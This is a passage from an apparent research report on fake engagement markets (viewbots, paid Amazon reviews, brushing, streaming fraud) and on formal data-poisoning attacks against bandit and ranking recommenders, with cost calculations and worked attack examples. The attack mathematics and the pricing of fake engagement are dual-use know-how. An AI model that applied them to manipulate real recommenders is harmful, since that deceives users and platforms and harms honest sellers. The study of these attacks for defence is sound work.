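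Tomas Stamulis, Surfshark's chief security officer, explains in Davison (2026), *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue*, that bots can produce views without a trusted account, while comments need unique text to get past spam filters. Two sellers are a small sample, and we can't tell from an advertised price whether the engagement is delivered or how long it lasts.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports an independent test by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, which bought engagement for 126 of its own posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025. The centre received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from about 30,000 fake accounts. The stated cost was €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction, though the report gives the same total for a separate test with advertisements. Some individual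 prices were much lower than Surfshark's. On X, €10 was enough for 156,000 views, or about six cents per thousand.

After four weeks, 43% of the fake engagement was still online on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky. At X's survival rate, removals raise the price of each lasting interaction to 2.3 times the original, which is still very little. The Russian social network VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts involved, but their engagement stayed up.

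Fake accounts are cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices from under one cent for an Instagram account to about 72 cents for one on VKontakte. Many platforms also ask new users to confirm a phone number, and a University of Cambridge index tracks the cost of passing this check with a fake profile. It is almost as low in the United States and Britain as in Russia. It is higher in Australia and Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. Euronews (2025) puts the price in Japan at $4.93 and lists Amazon among the platforms where fake accounts are cheapest. However, a new account is not equivalent to an established customer, and Amazon sellers who pay for reviews look for people who have written reviews before.

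Payments to sellers of fake engagement are hard to trace. Most of the sellers in the NATO centre's test took cryptocurrency, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace only four of ten payments from end to end.

### The cost of one unit of reward

A purchase costs more to fake than a click but also earns a larger reward. To compare them, divide the price of one false record by the reward it earns:

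cost per unit of reward = price of a false record / reward

In the camping shop, a click earns a reward of 1 and a purchase earns 5. Surfshark gives no price for shop clicks, but its price for YouTube views, $6.70 per thousand, can serve as a rough substitute. At that price, fake clicks would cost $0.0067 per unit of reward.

For the purchase, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, provide a formula. They studied Amazon sellers who refund customers in exchange for a five-star review. Because the seller first receives the price of the product from Amazon, minus a commission, most of the refund costs the seller nothing. What remains is

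cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon commission) + any extra payment to the customer

He and colleagues put the tax at 6.56%, the PayPal fee at 2.9% and the commission at 8% or 15%, depending on the category. Suppose the stove sells for $25, costs $15 to make and falls into the 8% category. Without an extra payment, a false purchase costs 15 + 25 × 0.1746 ≈ $19.37, or $3.87 per unit of reward, almost 600 times as much as the false click. A false purchase and a false click would cost the same per unit only if the shop counted a purchase as about 2,900 clicks.

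The gap remains large when the aim is to change a ranking. Suppose the shop runs a simple bandit and has shown the stove 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.20. The manufacturer wants to raise this above the lantern's 0.30. Each false record adds one showing as well as its reward, so n false clicks are enough when

(200 + n) / (1,000 + n) > 0.30

This takes 143 clicks, which cost about $0.96. With n purchases instead, the numerator becomes 200 + 5n, and 22 purchases are enough, but they cost $426. Clicks remain cheaper unless the shop filters out nearly 99.8% of them.

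Faking a signal can be profitable even when it is expensive. Each genuine sale of the stove earns the manufacturer $8 after production costs and commission, so 54 additional sales would pay for all 22 false purchases. He and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate that one fake review for such a product pays for itself after 2.4 additional sales, compared with 8.1 for a product that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make. Paid reviews are therefore most attractive for products with high margins, which may be the lower-quality ones. The calculation leaves out the risk that Amazon catches and bans the seller.

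### Viewer counts on Twitch

Viewbotting means using automated software to inflate a live stream's viewer count. According to Digiday's *WTF is viewbotting?* (2026), Twitch gives priority on its home page to streams with many viewers, and some streamers pay for bots in the hope of appearing there. If placement depends directly on the viewer count, fake viewers raise a stream's position immediately, without the system having to learn from their behavior.

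Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, said in May 2026 that viewbots have "almost no impact on the recommended sort", the default order for new viewers, according to Clownfish TV's *Twitch CEO claims viewbotting won't help streamers, but creators disagree* (2026). He said that 60% of sessions use that order, and that only 7% of five-minute plays come from browsing pages that rank streams by viewer count. Critics reply that the inflated number also appears next to recommended streams, where it attracts real viewers and sponsors. Clancy's figures do not rule this out. If real people click on a stream because it seems popular, the recommender may learn from those clicks even if it ignores viewer counts.

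Outside measurements cover only the public viewer count. Twitch began a crackdown on viewbots in August 2025, and the analytics company Streams Charts compared viewer numbers for the week before and the week after. Daily averages fell by 4% to 16%, and the largest drop in a single hour was 47%. Other differences between the two weeks, such as a big event in one of them, could also have affected these figures. Twitch told Dexerto that such third-party figures were incorrect, in a statement published in *Twitch viewership drops to lowest in 5 years amid viewbot crackdown* (2025). Streams Charts had also counted over 41,000 Twitch channels with at least one suspicious stream in the second quarter of 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Did Twitch undo its viewbot purge?* (2025). More than a tenth of those channels showed persistent signs of viewbotting.

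False views can come from real people. Fortune (2023) described streams embedded as tiny elements in game-guide web pages, so that people reading a guide could count as viewers of a stream they were not watching. A check for automated accounts would have missed them.

In May 2026, Twitch announced that it would cap the viewer count of channels that persistently use viewbots, at a level based on their earlier genuine traffic. Some users worried that attackers could now send bots to small streamers to reduce their reach, according to Engadget's *Twitch has new penalties for streamers caught viewbotting, CEO says* (2026). This would be the attack on a rival's stream described earlier, in which the penalty harms the targeted streamer. Streamers can appeal the penalty.

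### Refunded purchases on Amazon

Unusually direct evidence of false purchases comes from He and colleagues, whose research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. On an average day in 2020, about 23 such groups were active, with around 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to more than one. A recruit bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

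Amazon records this as an ordinary purchase by a real customer. Unlike in the staged purchase and return described earlier, the refund takes place outside the shop. Cancelling the reward for returned products would not help, because the shop has no record of a return.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the weekly number of reviews roughly doubled, and the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sales and search position improved for longer, but sales dropped significantly once recruitment ended. Sales also dropped for products with few reviews, so the campaigns did not usually give new products a lasting boost.

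The change in search position is the closest this study comes to measuring a recommender's response. It compares the same products before and after the campaign, and other things may have changed at the same time. Sellers tended to start recruiting when sales were falling, and some may also have advertised or cut prices. The recruits' own purchases count as sales too, so they account for part of the improvement in sales.

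To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in large numbers. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before it lost most of the benefit to their ratings, but otherwise behaved like sellers who had recruited at other times. In the version published in 2022, He and colleagues concluded from this comparison that manipulated ratings have a large causal effect on sales. Both groups of sellers had paid for purchases, so the difference between them mainly reflects how shoppers responded to the reviews and does not show what a recommender learned from the purchases.

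The reviews also misled people. After the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose considerably, especially for new products, and these reviews focused more on poor quality. Amazon deleted about half of the reviews of the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average to do so.

Sellers in this market promote their own products and rarely attack others. He and colleagues explain that a seller who buys a competitor's product to review it badly has to pay full price, while any benefit is spread across all the other competitors. Much of the theory of attacks on bandits assumes the opposite strategy, in which the attacker lowers the apparent rewards of every item except the target. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in *Beyond Reward Suppression* and study attackers who can only add false records before a bandit starts. They prove that if the target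 item earns close to the lowest possible reward, the most efficient attacks on UCB must use a substantial share of their records to promote it. They also note that genuine feedback gradually dilutes the advantage from this promotion. Sales on Amazon also fell after the campaigns, but shoppers' disappointment could explain this as well as dilution does.

### Brushing

In brushing, a seller places orders in the names of strangers without their consent and sends them a cheap item, which can cost much less to make than the listed product. The platform records a purchase and a delivery, with a real address and a tracking record, and someone can then post a review as a verified buyer.

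The best-known American case emerged in July 2020, when people across the country reported receiving packets of seeds they had not ordered. The US Department of Agriculture said it had no evidence of anything other than a brushing scam. Such parcels are evidence of false orders, though that evidence is lost when recipients throw the parcels away. They do not show whether the orders improved a product's ranking.

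### Artificial music streams

On 6 October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced the musician Michael Smith to 18 months in prison in the first American criminal case about streaming fraud, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). Between 2017 and 2024, Smith used thousands of fake accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on services including Spotify and YouTube Music. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and must pay back almost $8.1 million.

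Smith needed accounts for the bots, people to register them and debit cards to pay for them. Some of the accounts were on family plans. In 2017, Smith estimated that the bots could produce 661,440 streams a day and earn $1,207,128 a year in royalties, according to the indictment quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots* (2024). That is half a cent per stream. By April 2023, the bots were playing Smith's songs 80.9 million times a month through family plans on YouTube Music alone, compared with 9.3 million plays through such plans for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to a prosecutors' release quoted in Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026).

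These figures show how much false dwell time entered the services' royalty accounts, but little about its effect on recommendations. Smith did not need to make any song popular. If the plays in April 2023 were spread evenly over 200,000 songs, each song received about 400 that month, hardly enough to make it a hit. A recommender could still have learned from these plays if its reward counted songs that the listener searched for, which the reward of the music recommender described earlier does not.

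### False co-visits on live recommenders

The clearest evidence that false behaviour changed recommendations on real platforms is almost ten years old. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested five services: YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A system can build such a list by counting co-visits, the number of times users visited both of two items, and correcting for each item's popularity:

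similarity of i and j = wᵢⱼ / f(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of co-visits, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the total visits to each item. According to earlier publications from the companies, YouTube divided wᵢⱼ by the product wᵢ · wⱼ, and Amazon divided it by the square root of that product. Dividing this way keeps very popular items from filling every list, but it also makes obscure items easier to promote.

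Suppose a video about tents has 100 co-visits with a film trailer that has 10,000 views, and 20 with a stove video that has 200 views. YouTube's formula ranks candidates for the tent video's list by wᵢⱼ / wⱼ, their co-visits divided by their own views, because wᵢ is the same for all of them. The trailer scores 0.01 and the stove video 0.10, so the stove video ranks higher despite having fewer co-visits, because it has so few views. YouTube limited this effect by excluding videos below a minimum popularity.

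On each service, Yang and colleagues chose 20 items to promote and 20 to push out of recommendation lists, then sent automated visits from a single computer for three weeks. On YouTube, each promoted video appeared on average in the lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. More than half of the attempts to enter a particular list succeeded, usually after one to two days. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others. Attempts on eBay succeeded less often than on YouTube, partly because eBay did not publish view counts, so the researchers had to estimate them.

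They also tested personal recommendations on YouTube, using 25 accounts they had created to avoid affecting real users. As they added more false co-visits, more of these accounts received the target video among their first ten recommendations.

The researchers observed the recommendation lists directly, so their evidence is stronger than a change in a public counter. The results for promotion are more convincing than those for demotion, because demotion counted as successful whenever the item was missing from the list, and items can drop out for other reasons. The Amazon results cover only slow sellers. Once an item had sold about five times within a certain period, Amazon replaced its list with one based on purchases, and the researchers excluded such items. They did not attack purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products.

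The experiments support two premises of the argument for reward manipulation, that outsiders could supply false behaviour and enough of it to matter. But these systems counted co-visits and did not necessarily maximise a reward, so the experiments do not show how false behaviour would have affected a policy trained on rewards. The systems have also changed a great deal since 2017.

### The law on fake engagement

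The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case in February 2019 against a weight-loss supplement seller that had bought fake reviews on Amazon, as He and colleagues note. The FTC had no specific rule on paid reviews until October 2024, when its Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials took effect. The rule bans buying or selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative.

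The rule also bans selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, views, plays and likes from bots. This ban covers only people who knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and only if the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. The rule defines these indicators as metrics that the public uses to judge influence. A fake click that feeds a shop's recommender but isn't shown to the public would therefore appear to fall outside the ban, though it may still break the shop's terms or amount to fraud.

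The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned false consumer reviews and endorsements since May 2022, including those a business commissions. The ban also covers misrepresenting social endorsements, such as likes, to promote products. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into fake reviews in May 2020, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned submitting or commissioning them since April 2025.

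These laws mainly protect people from deception. Smith's case concerned a different wrong, because the streaming services themselves paid royalties for listening that never took place. A prosecutor could take the same approach to recommender manipulation that brought in money under false pretences, but would have to prove the fraud, not just that the recommendations changed.

### How much false feedback reaches training

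Platforms rarely publish how much false behaviour their recommenders learn from. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but gives no such figure for Instagram, and that YouTube reports how many channels it removes for spam and scams. Twitch refuses to say where it applies its new caps because it believes the information would help viewbot sellers. A complete count of removed accounts would still not show how many of their clicks a recommender had already learned from.

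In the NATO centre's test, sellers delivered about 76.5% of the fake engagement within three days. A recommender that trains on new events within a day, as YouTube's did in 2018, could learn from such engagement long before the platform removed it, unless a filter blocked it first. Amazon took more than 100 days to delete the reviews, so its recommender could also have learned from the purchases behind them in that time, if those purchases counted as reward.

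Public counters can't show how much fake engagement reaches a recommender's training data, because a platform may keep several counts of the same behaviour. Twitch told Digiday that its system for counting views is completely separate from the one that charges advertisers. A recommender's training data could be cleaner or less clean than the public counter. To find out, an operator would have to count the events in an earlier recommender's training data that it has since identified as fake. That count would be a minimum, because it would omit any fakes the operator never found.

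## Altering feedback to a recommender that looks one step ahead

These cases don't show how much false feedback it takes to change what a recommender learns. Mathematical work on bandit algorithms gives more precise answers, but it assumes an unusually powerful attacker who can change every reward before it reaches the learner. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that such an attacker can make epsilon-greedy and UCB show an inferior item almost all the time, with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

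In each round, the learner shows an item and the user's response produces a reward r. The attacker sees the item and the reward, then gives the learner r − α instead of r. The attack cost is the total size of these changes, Σ|α|. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses and how much rewards vary, but not the items' true average rewards.

Jun and colleagues imagine a large platform on which separate machines choose items, collect rewards and update the policy. Someone with access to the links between the machines could tamper with the rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues (2020) concede that this may be barely feasible, because authentication and encryption usually protect such links.

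### Lowering the rewards of competing items

An attacker who knew the true averages could use what Jun and colleagues call an oracle attack. Whenever the learner shows an item other than the target, the attacker subtracts

α = max(0, the item's average − the target's average + ε)

where ε is a small margin. Suppose the folding chair is the target in the camping shop and ε is 0.05. The attacker subtracts 0.25 from every reward for the lantern and 0.15 from every reward for the stove, and leaves the chair's rewards alone. Both competitors now average 0.05, so the chair, at 0.10, looks like the best item. A learner with low regret will then show the chair in nearly every round, because that is how it would treat an item that really was the best.

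Real attackers rarely know the averages. They could subtract the same amount from every competitor's reward, but the result depends on whether that amount exceeds the largest gap between a competitor and the target, which is 0.20 here.

| Average reward in the learner's records | Lantern | Stove | Chair (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Oracle attack, ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
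| Fixed reduction of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Fixed reduction of 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

With a reduction of 0.15, the lantern stays ahead and the shop continues to recommend it. The attacker spends resources on every one of those recommendations and gains nothing. A reduction of 0.25 works but takes more from the stove than necessary. An attacker who doesn't know the largest gap therefore risks choosing a reduction that is too small to work or needlessly large.

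### Estimating the gaps during the attack

Jun and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing averages as the data come in. Against UCB, the attacker makes the smallest change that keeps the recorded average of the item just shown at or below

the target's average so far − 2β − Δ₀

Here Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker chooses, and β allows for error in the target's average. After n showings of the target,

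β(n) = √[ (2σ² / n) · ln(π²Kn² / 3δ) ]

where K is the number of items, δ is the accepted probability of failure and σ measures how much individual rewards vary. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always large enough. The threshold contains β twice because the target's average may be too high now and too low later.

A news site has ten articles. Readers click on the target article 30% of the time and on each of the other nine 40% of the time. The attacker sets Δ₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Once the site has shown the target 1,000 times, 2β is about 0.20, so the attacker has to keep every other article's average reward at or below 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.40. Another article has four recorded rewards that average −0.40 when a reader clicks on it. The five rewards may total at most −2.0, and the first four already total −1.6, so the attacker replaces the click's reward of 1 with −0.4, a change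 of 1.4.

This version of UCB adds a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n) to each article's average, which for σ = 0.5 is almost the same as the bonus in the camping shop's formula. Since the attack keeps every other article at least Δ₀ behind, the site can show such an article again only while its bonus is larger than Δ₀:

3σ√(ln t / n) > Δ₀, which means n < 9σ² ln t / Δ₀²

Counting the first showings as well, Jun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB shows items other than the target in at most

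(K − 1) · (2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀²)

of T rounds. For ten articles and a million rounds, this is 9 × (2 + 9 × 13.8), or about 1,140 showings. The target gets all the others, more than 99.8% of the total.

In simulations with two items, the attack did better than the theorem's guarantee. UCB showed the inferior item in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Epsilon-greedy showed it in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with six. In the UCB simulations, most of the total change to the feedback came near the beginning, when a few large alterations lowered the better item's average so much that UCB did not show it again for a long time.

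### Why suppression costs less than promotion

The attacker needs to alter feedback only when the site shows an article other than the target, and the attack makes those showings rare. After a few bad results, UCB stops showing a suppressed article until its slowly growing exploration bonus is large enough for UCB to try it again. Running for ten million rounds instead of one million would raise the limit from 1,140 showings to only about 1,320.

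The theorem also limits the cost. For each suppressed article, the total change is at most

n × (its lead over the target + Δ₀ + 4β(n))

In the example, n is about 126 and β(n) about 0.25, so the nine articles together cost at most 1,830.

Raising the target's rewards instead would require a much larger total change. The target's average reward has to rise by at least 0.1 to catch up, and in a successful attack the site shows the target nearly a million times, so the attacker would have to add about 100,000 in total. Twice as many rounds would require twice as much. One huge reward at the start wouldn't reduce the total, because genuine rewards would dilute it in the average.

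The logarithmic cost also depends on how the learner explores. The result for epsilon-greedy assumes that the share of random rounds falls in proportion to 1/t. If the news site instead kept this share at 10%, as the camping shop did, it would show each of the other nine articles about 10,000 times at random in a million rounds, however bad their records looked. Keeping their averages down would cost at least 9,000, growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Constant exploration wastes some recommendations, but it also prevents an attacker from permanently removing an item at low cost.

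### The lowest possible cost

Jun and colleagues noticed that a single large reduction can be more efficient than many small ones. If the attacker knows the number of rounds, T, in advance, the best margin Δ₀ is proportional to σ√(ln T), and the total size of the alterations then grows only with √(ln T). In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Shiliang Zuo (2020) achieved nearly the same growth without knowing T, by increasing the margin exponentially each time a suppressed item returns. The number of returns then grows only with ln ln T.

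The same method works against Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a random plausible average for each item and shows the item with the highest draw. Shiliang Zuo simulated two items whose true averages differed by 1, over a million rounds:

| σ | Cost of the 2018 attack on UCB | Cost of the newer attack on UCB | Cost of the newer attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
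| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

In every trial of the newer attacks, the learner showed the better item at most twice. The total change of 15.9 is therefore made to only one or two records, whose rewards must be far below anything a user could produce. An operator who rejected impossible values would stop this attack, even though the total change is tiny.

Shiliang Zuo also proved a lower bound for UCB with two items and normally distributed rewards. If T is large enough and the attacker spends less than

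gap + 0.22σ√(ln T) − 1

then, with probability 0.9, UCB still shows the better item in more than one round in 26. Any attack that makes such rounds rarer must therefore have a cost that grows at least with √(ln T), so the newer attack is close to the best possible.

However, the bound is useless for estimating the actual cost on a site like the one in the example. With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives the gap minus 0.59, which is negative when the gap is 0.1. It would become positive only after about 10²⁹ rounds.

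For epsilon-greedy with exploration that declines over time, the total change an attacker must make to the feedback grows with ln T, so in the long run this simple algorithm takes more tampering to manipulate than UCB. Its random rounds recommend the better item more often, and the attacker has to alter the feedback each time.

### Unknown algorithms and overnight updates

The attacks described so far are tailored to a known algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack for someone who doesn't know which algorithm the platform uses. The attacker estimates from the genuine rewards how far each item could be ahead of the target, and subtracts that amount from the item's reward. Liu and Shroff conclude that this attack can defeat any bandit algorithm with low regret, using only a logarithmic budget.

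Garcelon and colleagues found a weakness in the argument. The estimates improve over time, so the size of the reductions changes, and the average rewards the learner sees change too. Guarantees of low regret usually assume stable averages, so they don't ensure that every low-regret learner will settle on the target. Garcelon and colleagues instead replace every reward for a non-target item with random noise that averages zero. This gives the learner a stable problem in which the target is the best item, as long as the target's average reward is positive. The proof covers any low-regret learner and also applies to contextual bandits.

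Liu and Shroff also consider a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. The attacker can alter the whole day's log before the update and wants the target to come first afterwards. For epsilon-greedy and UCB, the attacker can find the smallest alteration, measured by the sum of the squared changes, by solving a standard optimisation problem.

In this setting, promoting the target can be the better strategy. Suppose the log contains 800 showings of a popular article and 50 of the target, and the attacker has to close a gap of 0.20 for epsilon-greedy. The smallest change that does this raises each of the target's rewards by about 0.19 and lowers each of the popular article's by about 0.01, because an average of 50 records is easier to move than an average of 800. The target needs to be ahead only at this one update. If the site then shows it 100,000 times,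 the altered records have almost no effect on its average, and the attacker would have to alter the logs again to keep it ahead.

### Keeping the altered feedback to valid clicks

A log of clicks contains only zeros and ones, so it has no room for a reward of −0.4 or for an increase of 0.19. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover rewards with such limits. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, adapted the attack on UCB to them. (The first author is Jinhang Zuo, not Shiliang Zuo.)

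The attacker can lower a reward only by deleting a click, so it cannot always make the change that the earlier method requires. If the method requires a reduction of 0.3, the attacker can only delete the whole click or do nothing. If it requires a reduction of 1.4, or any reduction when the reader has not clicked, no valid change is large enough.

Zuo and colleagues give each competing article a quota of recorded clicks:

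quota = showings of the article × max(0, the target's click rate so far − 2β − Δ₀)

The attacker deletes a new click if it would take the article over its quota. Suppose readers have clicked on the target in half of its showings, 2β is 0.20 and Δ₀ is 0.10. The threshold, the part of the formula after the multiplication sign, is then 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. Another article has 4 recorded clicks from 20 showings, and a reader clicks on it at the 21st. Its quota is now 21 × 0.20 = 4.2, so the attacker deletes the fifth click.

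Suppose that readers ignore the target for a while, and the threshold drops to 0.10 before the other article appears again. The other article's quota for 22 showings is now only 2.2 clicks, but the log already contains 4, and the attacker can't go back and delete them. The attacker therefore returns to 0.20, the last threshold the article could meet. Zuo and colleagues call this conservative estimation. They prove that the attacker can always meet the older threshold by deleting at most the current click. The older threshold is also safe, because with high probability it too is below the target's true click rate by more than the margin.

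According to their theorem, UCB shows items other than the target in at most

(K − 1) · (1 + 3 ln T / Δ₀²)

rounds. With ten articles, a million rounds and a margin of 0.5, the limit is about 1,500, not much higher than the 1,140 for unrestricted rewards.

### Targets with low click rates

That figure of 1,500 doesn't apply to the news site in the example, because readers click on the target only 30% of the time. Subtracting a margin of 0.5 gives a negative number, so the formula sets the threshold to zero and the attacker deletes every click on the other nine articles. Their recorded click rates are then zero, only 0.30 below the target's. But the proof still uses the full margin of 0.5, which would require negative click rates.

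The consequences follow from the UCB formula itself. An article with no recorded clicks has only its bonus, so the site continues to show it until

1.5√(ln t / n) = the target's click rate + the target's own bonus

Solving this for nine competing articles over a million rounds gives approximately:

| Target's click rate | Showings of the other nine articles | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
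| 5% | 90,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 694,000 | 69% |

If an attacker can only delete clicks on competing articles, no attack is stronger than deleting all of them, because click rates can't fall below zero. When the target's click rate is 1%, a million rounds are too few for this attack to succeed. UCB needs more data to distinguish 1% from zero, so it shows the other articles most of the time. The attack still works in the long run, because the number of times UCB shows the other articles grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

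With a smaller margin, the theorem would apply to the target with a 30% click rate, but its guarantee would be weaker. At Δ₀ = 0.1, the limit rises to about 37,000 showings.

Zuo and colleagues compared their method with a version of the 2018 attack that deletes a click whenever the original formula calls for any reduction. They used two items, a margin of 0.1 and targets with click rates from 3% to 15%. Their method deleted fewer clicks and led to more showings of the target. But the simulation lasted only 10,000 rounds, and 2β was still about 0.07 at the end. The threshold therefore stayed at zero throughout, even for a target with a 15% click rate, so the simulation tested little more than deleting every click on the competitor.

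### Ranked lists and click models

Most recommenders show several items at once, and users don't look at every one. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. A learner needs a click model to distinguish the two.

In the *position-based model*, each place on the list has a fixed probability of being looked at, and the user may click on several items. In the *cascade model*, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. Suppose the camping shop lists the lantern, the stove and the chair in that order, and that users who look at these items click on them with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Under the position-based model, users might look at the three places with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.

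| Item | Chance of a click, position-based | Chance of a click, cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Stove | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 |
| Chair | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.056 |

The learner also has to fill the rest of the list. If the attacker suppresses every item except the target, some suppressed items still appear, and the attacker has to delete clicks on them in every round. In simulations by Zuo and colleagues, the amount of feedback the attacker had to alter in this simple attack grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and the attack still failed to get the target recommended consistently. In their own attack, the attacker therefore picks enough other items at random to fill the list alongside the target, and suppresses only the remaining items.

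Under the position-based model, each suppressed item can return to the list a number of times proportional to

ln T / (χ² · Δ₀²)

where χ is the probability that the user looks at the last place. If this probability is 0.5 instead of 1, the limit is four times as high. The learner gets less information from each showing, so it takes longer to give up on an item.

The cascade model requires more care, because if a user clicks on the lantern and the attacker deletes that click, the learner treats everything below the lantern as seen and rejected. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) points out that attacks designed for single items can fail in this way. Zuo and colleagues solve the problem by moving the click to the next item from the favoured group on the list, if there is one. The log still contains at most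 one click per list, as the model requires.

The guarantee for the cascade model limits how often other items are shown, but it weakens as lists get longer. Calculating the limit involves dividing by the product of the click probabilities of the most attractive items, with one fewer item in the product than there are places in the list. With ten places and probabilities of 0.3, that product is about 0.00002. The limit then exceeds a million showings even for a large margin, so the theorem guarantees nothing over a million rounds.

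The simulated attacks nevertheless succeeded. In one set, Zuo and colleagues generated clicks from probabilities derived from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, instead of showing lists to real users. The simulation used 100 films, lists of ten and 100,000 rounds. They compared their method with one that deletes every click outside the favoured group. Both methods got the target onto the list about equally often, but theirs changed 40% less feedback under the position-based model and over 50% less under the cascade model.

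Zuo and colleagues also describe an attack for any click model and any learner that makes only a logarithmic number of mistakes. It deletes each click on a competitor with a probability of at least

(the competitor's click rate − the target's click rate) / the competitor's click rate

With the lantern's click rate at 0.30 and the chair's at 0.10, deleting two thirds of the lantern's clicks brings it down to the chair's level. The attacker has to estimate both rates cautiously and so deletes more clicks than necessary. Because the estimates change over time, the objection that Garcelon and colleagues raised against Liu and Shroff seems to apply here too.

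### Attacks that stop early

Some ranking algorithms make decisions that they rarely or never revisit. BatchRank, for instance, splits items into better and worse groups once it has enough evidence, and then always places the better group higher. Wang and colleagues exploit this with an attack that registers a click on the target whenever it appears, deletes all other clicks, and stops as soon as the algorithm puts the target in a group of its own. For BatchRank with K items and T rounds in total, attacking for 16K ln T rounds is enough, or about 11,000 rounds with 50 items and a million rounds in total. The attack also works against TopRank, a related algorithm that ranks items by comparing them in pairs.

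Wang and colleagues also study an attacker who changes the list instead of the clicks, for example through a malicious browser extension. The attacker first adds very unattractive items to the catalogue. When the ranking algorithm recommends a competitor, the extension shows the user one of these items in its place. The user really does ignore the item shown, but the algorithm records that the user ignored the competitor.

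UCB is harder to defeat with an attack that stops early, because it returns to neglected items and learns from genuine clicks that they are better than their records suggest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, whose attackers control the opening rounds but can't see anyone else's clicks, found a way to prevent this. They begin by clicking on nothing at all, for

K · ⌈α ln T / (m · w²)⌉

rounds under the cascade model. Here m is the number of places on the list, α > 1 is a setting of the learner that controls how much it explores, and w is a number below both 1/m and the click probability of every item that the group wants to promote. By the end of this phase, the learner's index for every item has dropped to w or less.

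Next, the group clicks on each of its chosen items in turn until the item's index rises above w, then stops. The chosen items' true click probabilities are higher than w, so genuine clicks very probably keep their indexes there. The other items stay below w, even if they are more attractive, and the learner never shows them again, so it never collects the genuine clicks that would correct its mistake.

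Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, with lists of three and 500,000 rounds. They counted a rating above three stars as a click. Under the cascade model, the results were:

| Attack | Manipulations | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,233 |
| Early-stopping attack adapted from Wang and colleagues | 11,265 | 15,090 |
| Continuous attack by Zuo and colleagues | 2,927 | 145,700 |
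| Attack by Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 11,265 | 147,300 |

The attack without access to the clicks did as much damage as the continuous one but needed almost four times as many manipulations. The adapted early-stopping attack used the same number but caused only a tenth of the regret. Results were similar under the position-based model, where the new attack took 12,811 rounds.

In both cases the manipulation took up less than 3% of all rounds, but this share depends heavily on how attractive the promoted items are. The least attractive film in the experiment had a click probability of 8.2%, which allowed a w of 0.08. Because the formula divides by w², lowering w to 0.01 would extend the first phase from 10,260 rounds to about 656,000, which is longer than the entire experiment.

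## Adding fake users instead of altering real feedback

Zeng and colleagues argue that an attacker can use fake accounts to add valid records for any item without changing genuine ones. This is their reply to the obvious objection that an outsider cannot overwrite a genuine click.

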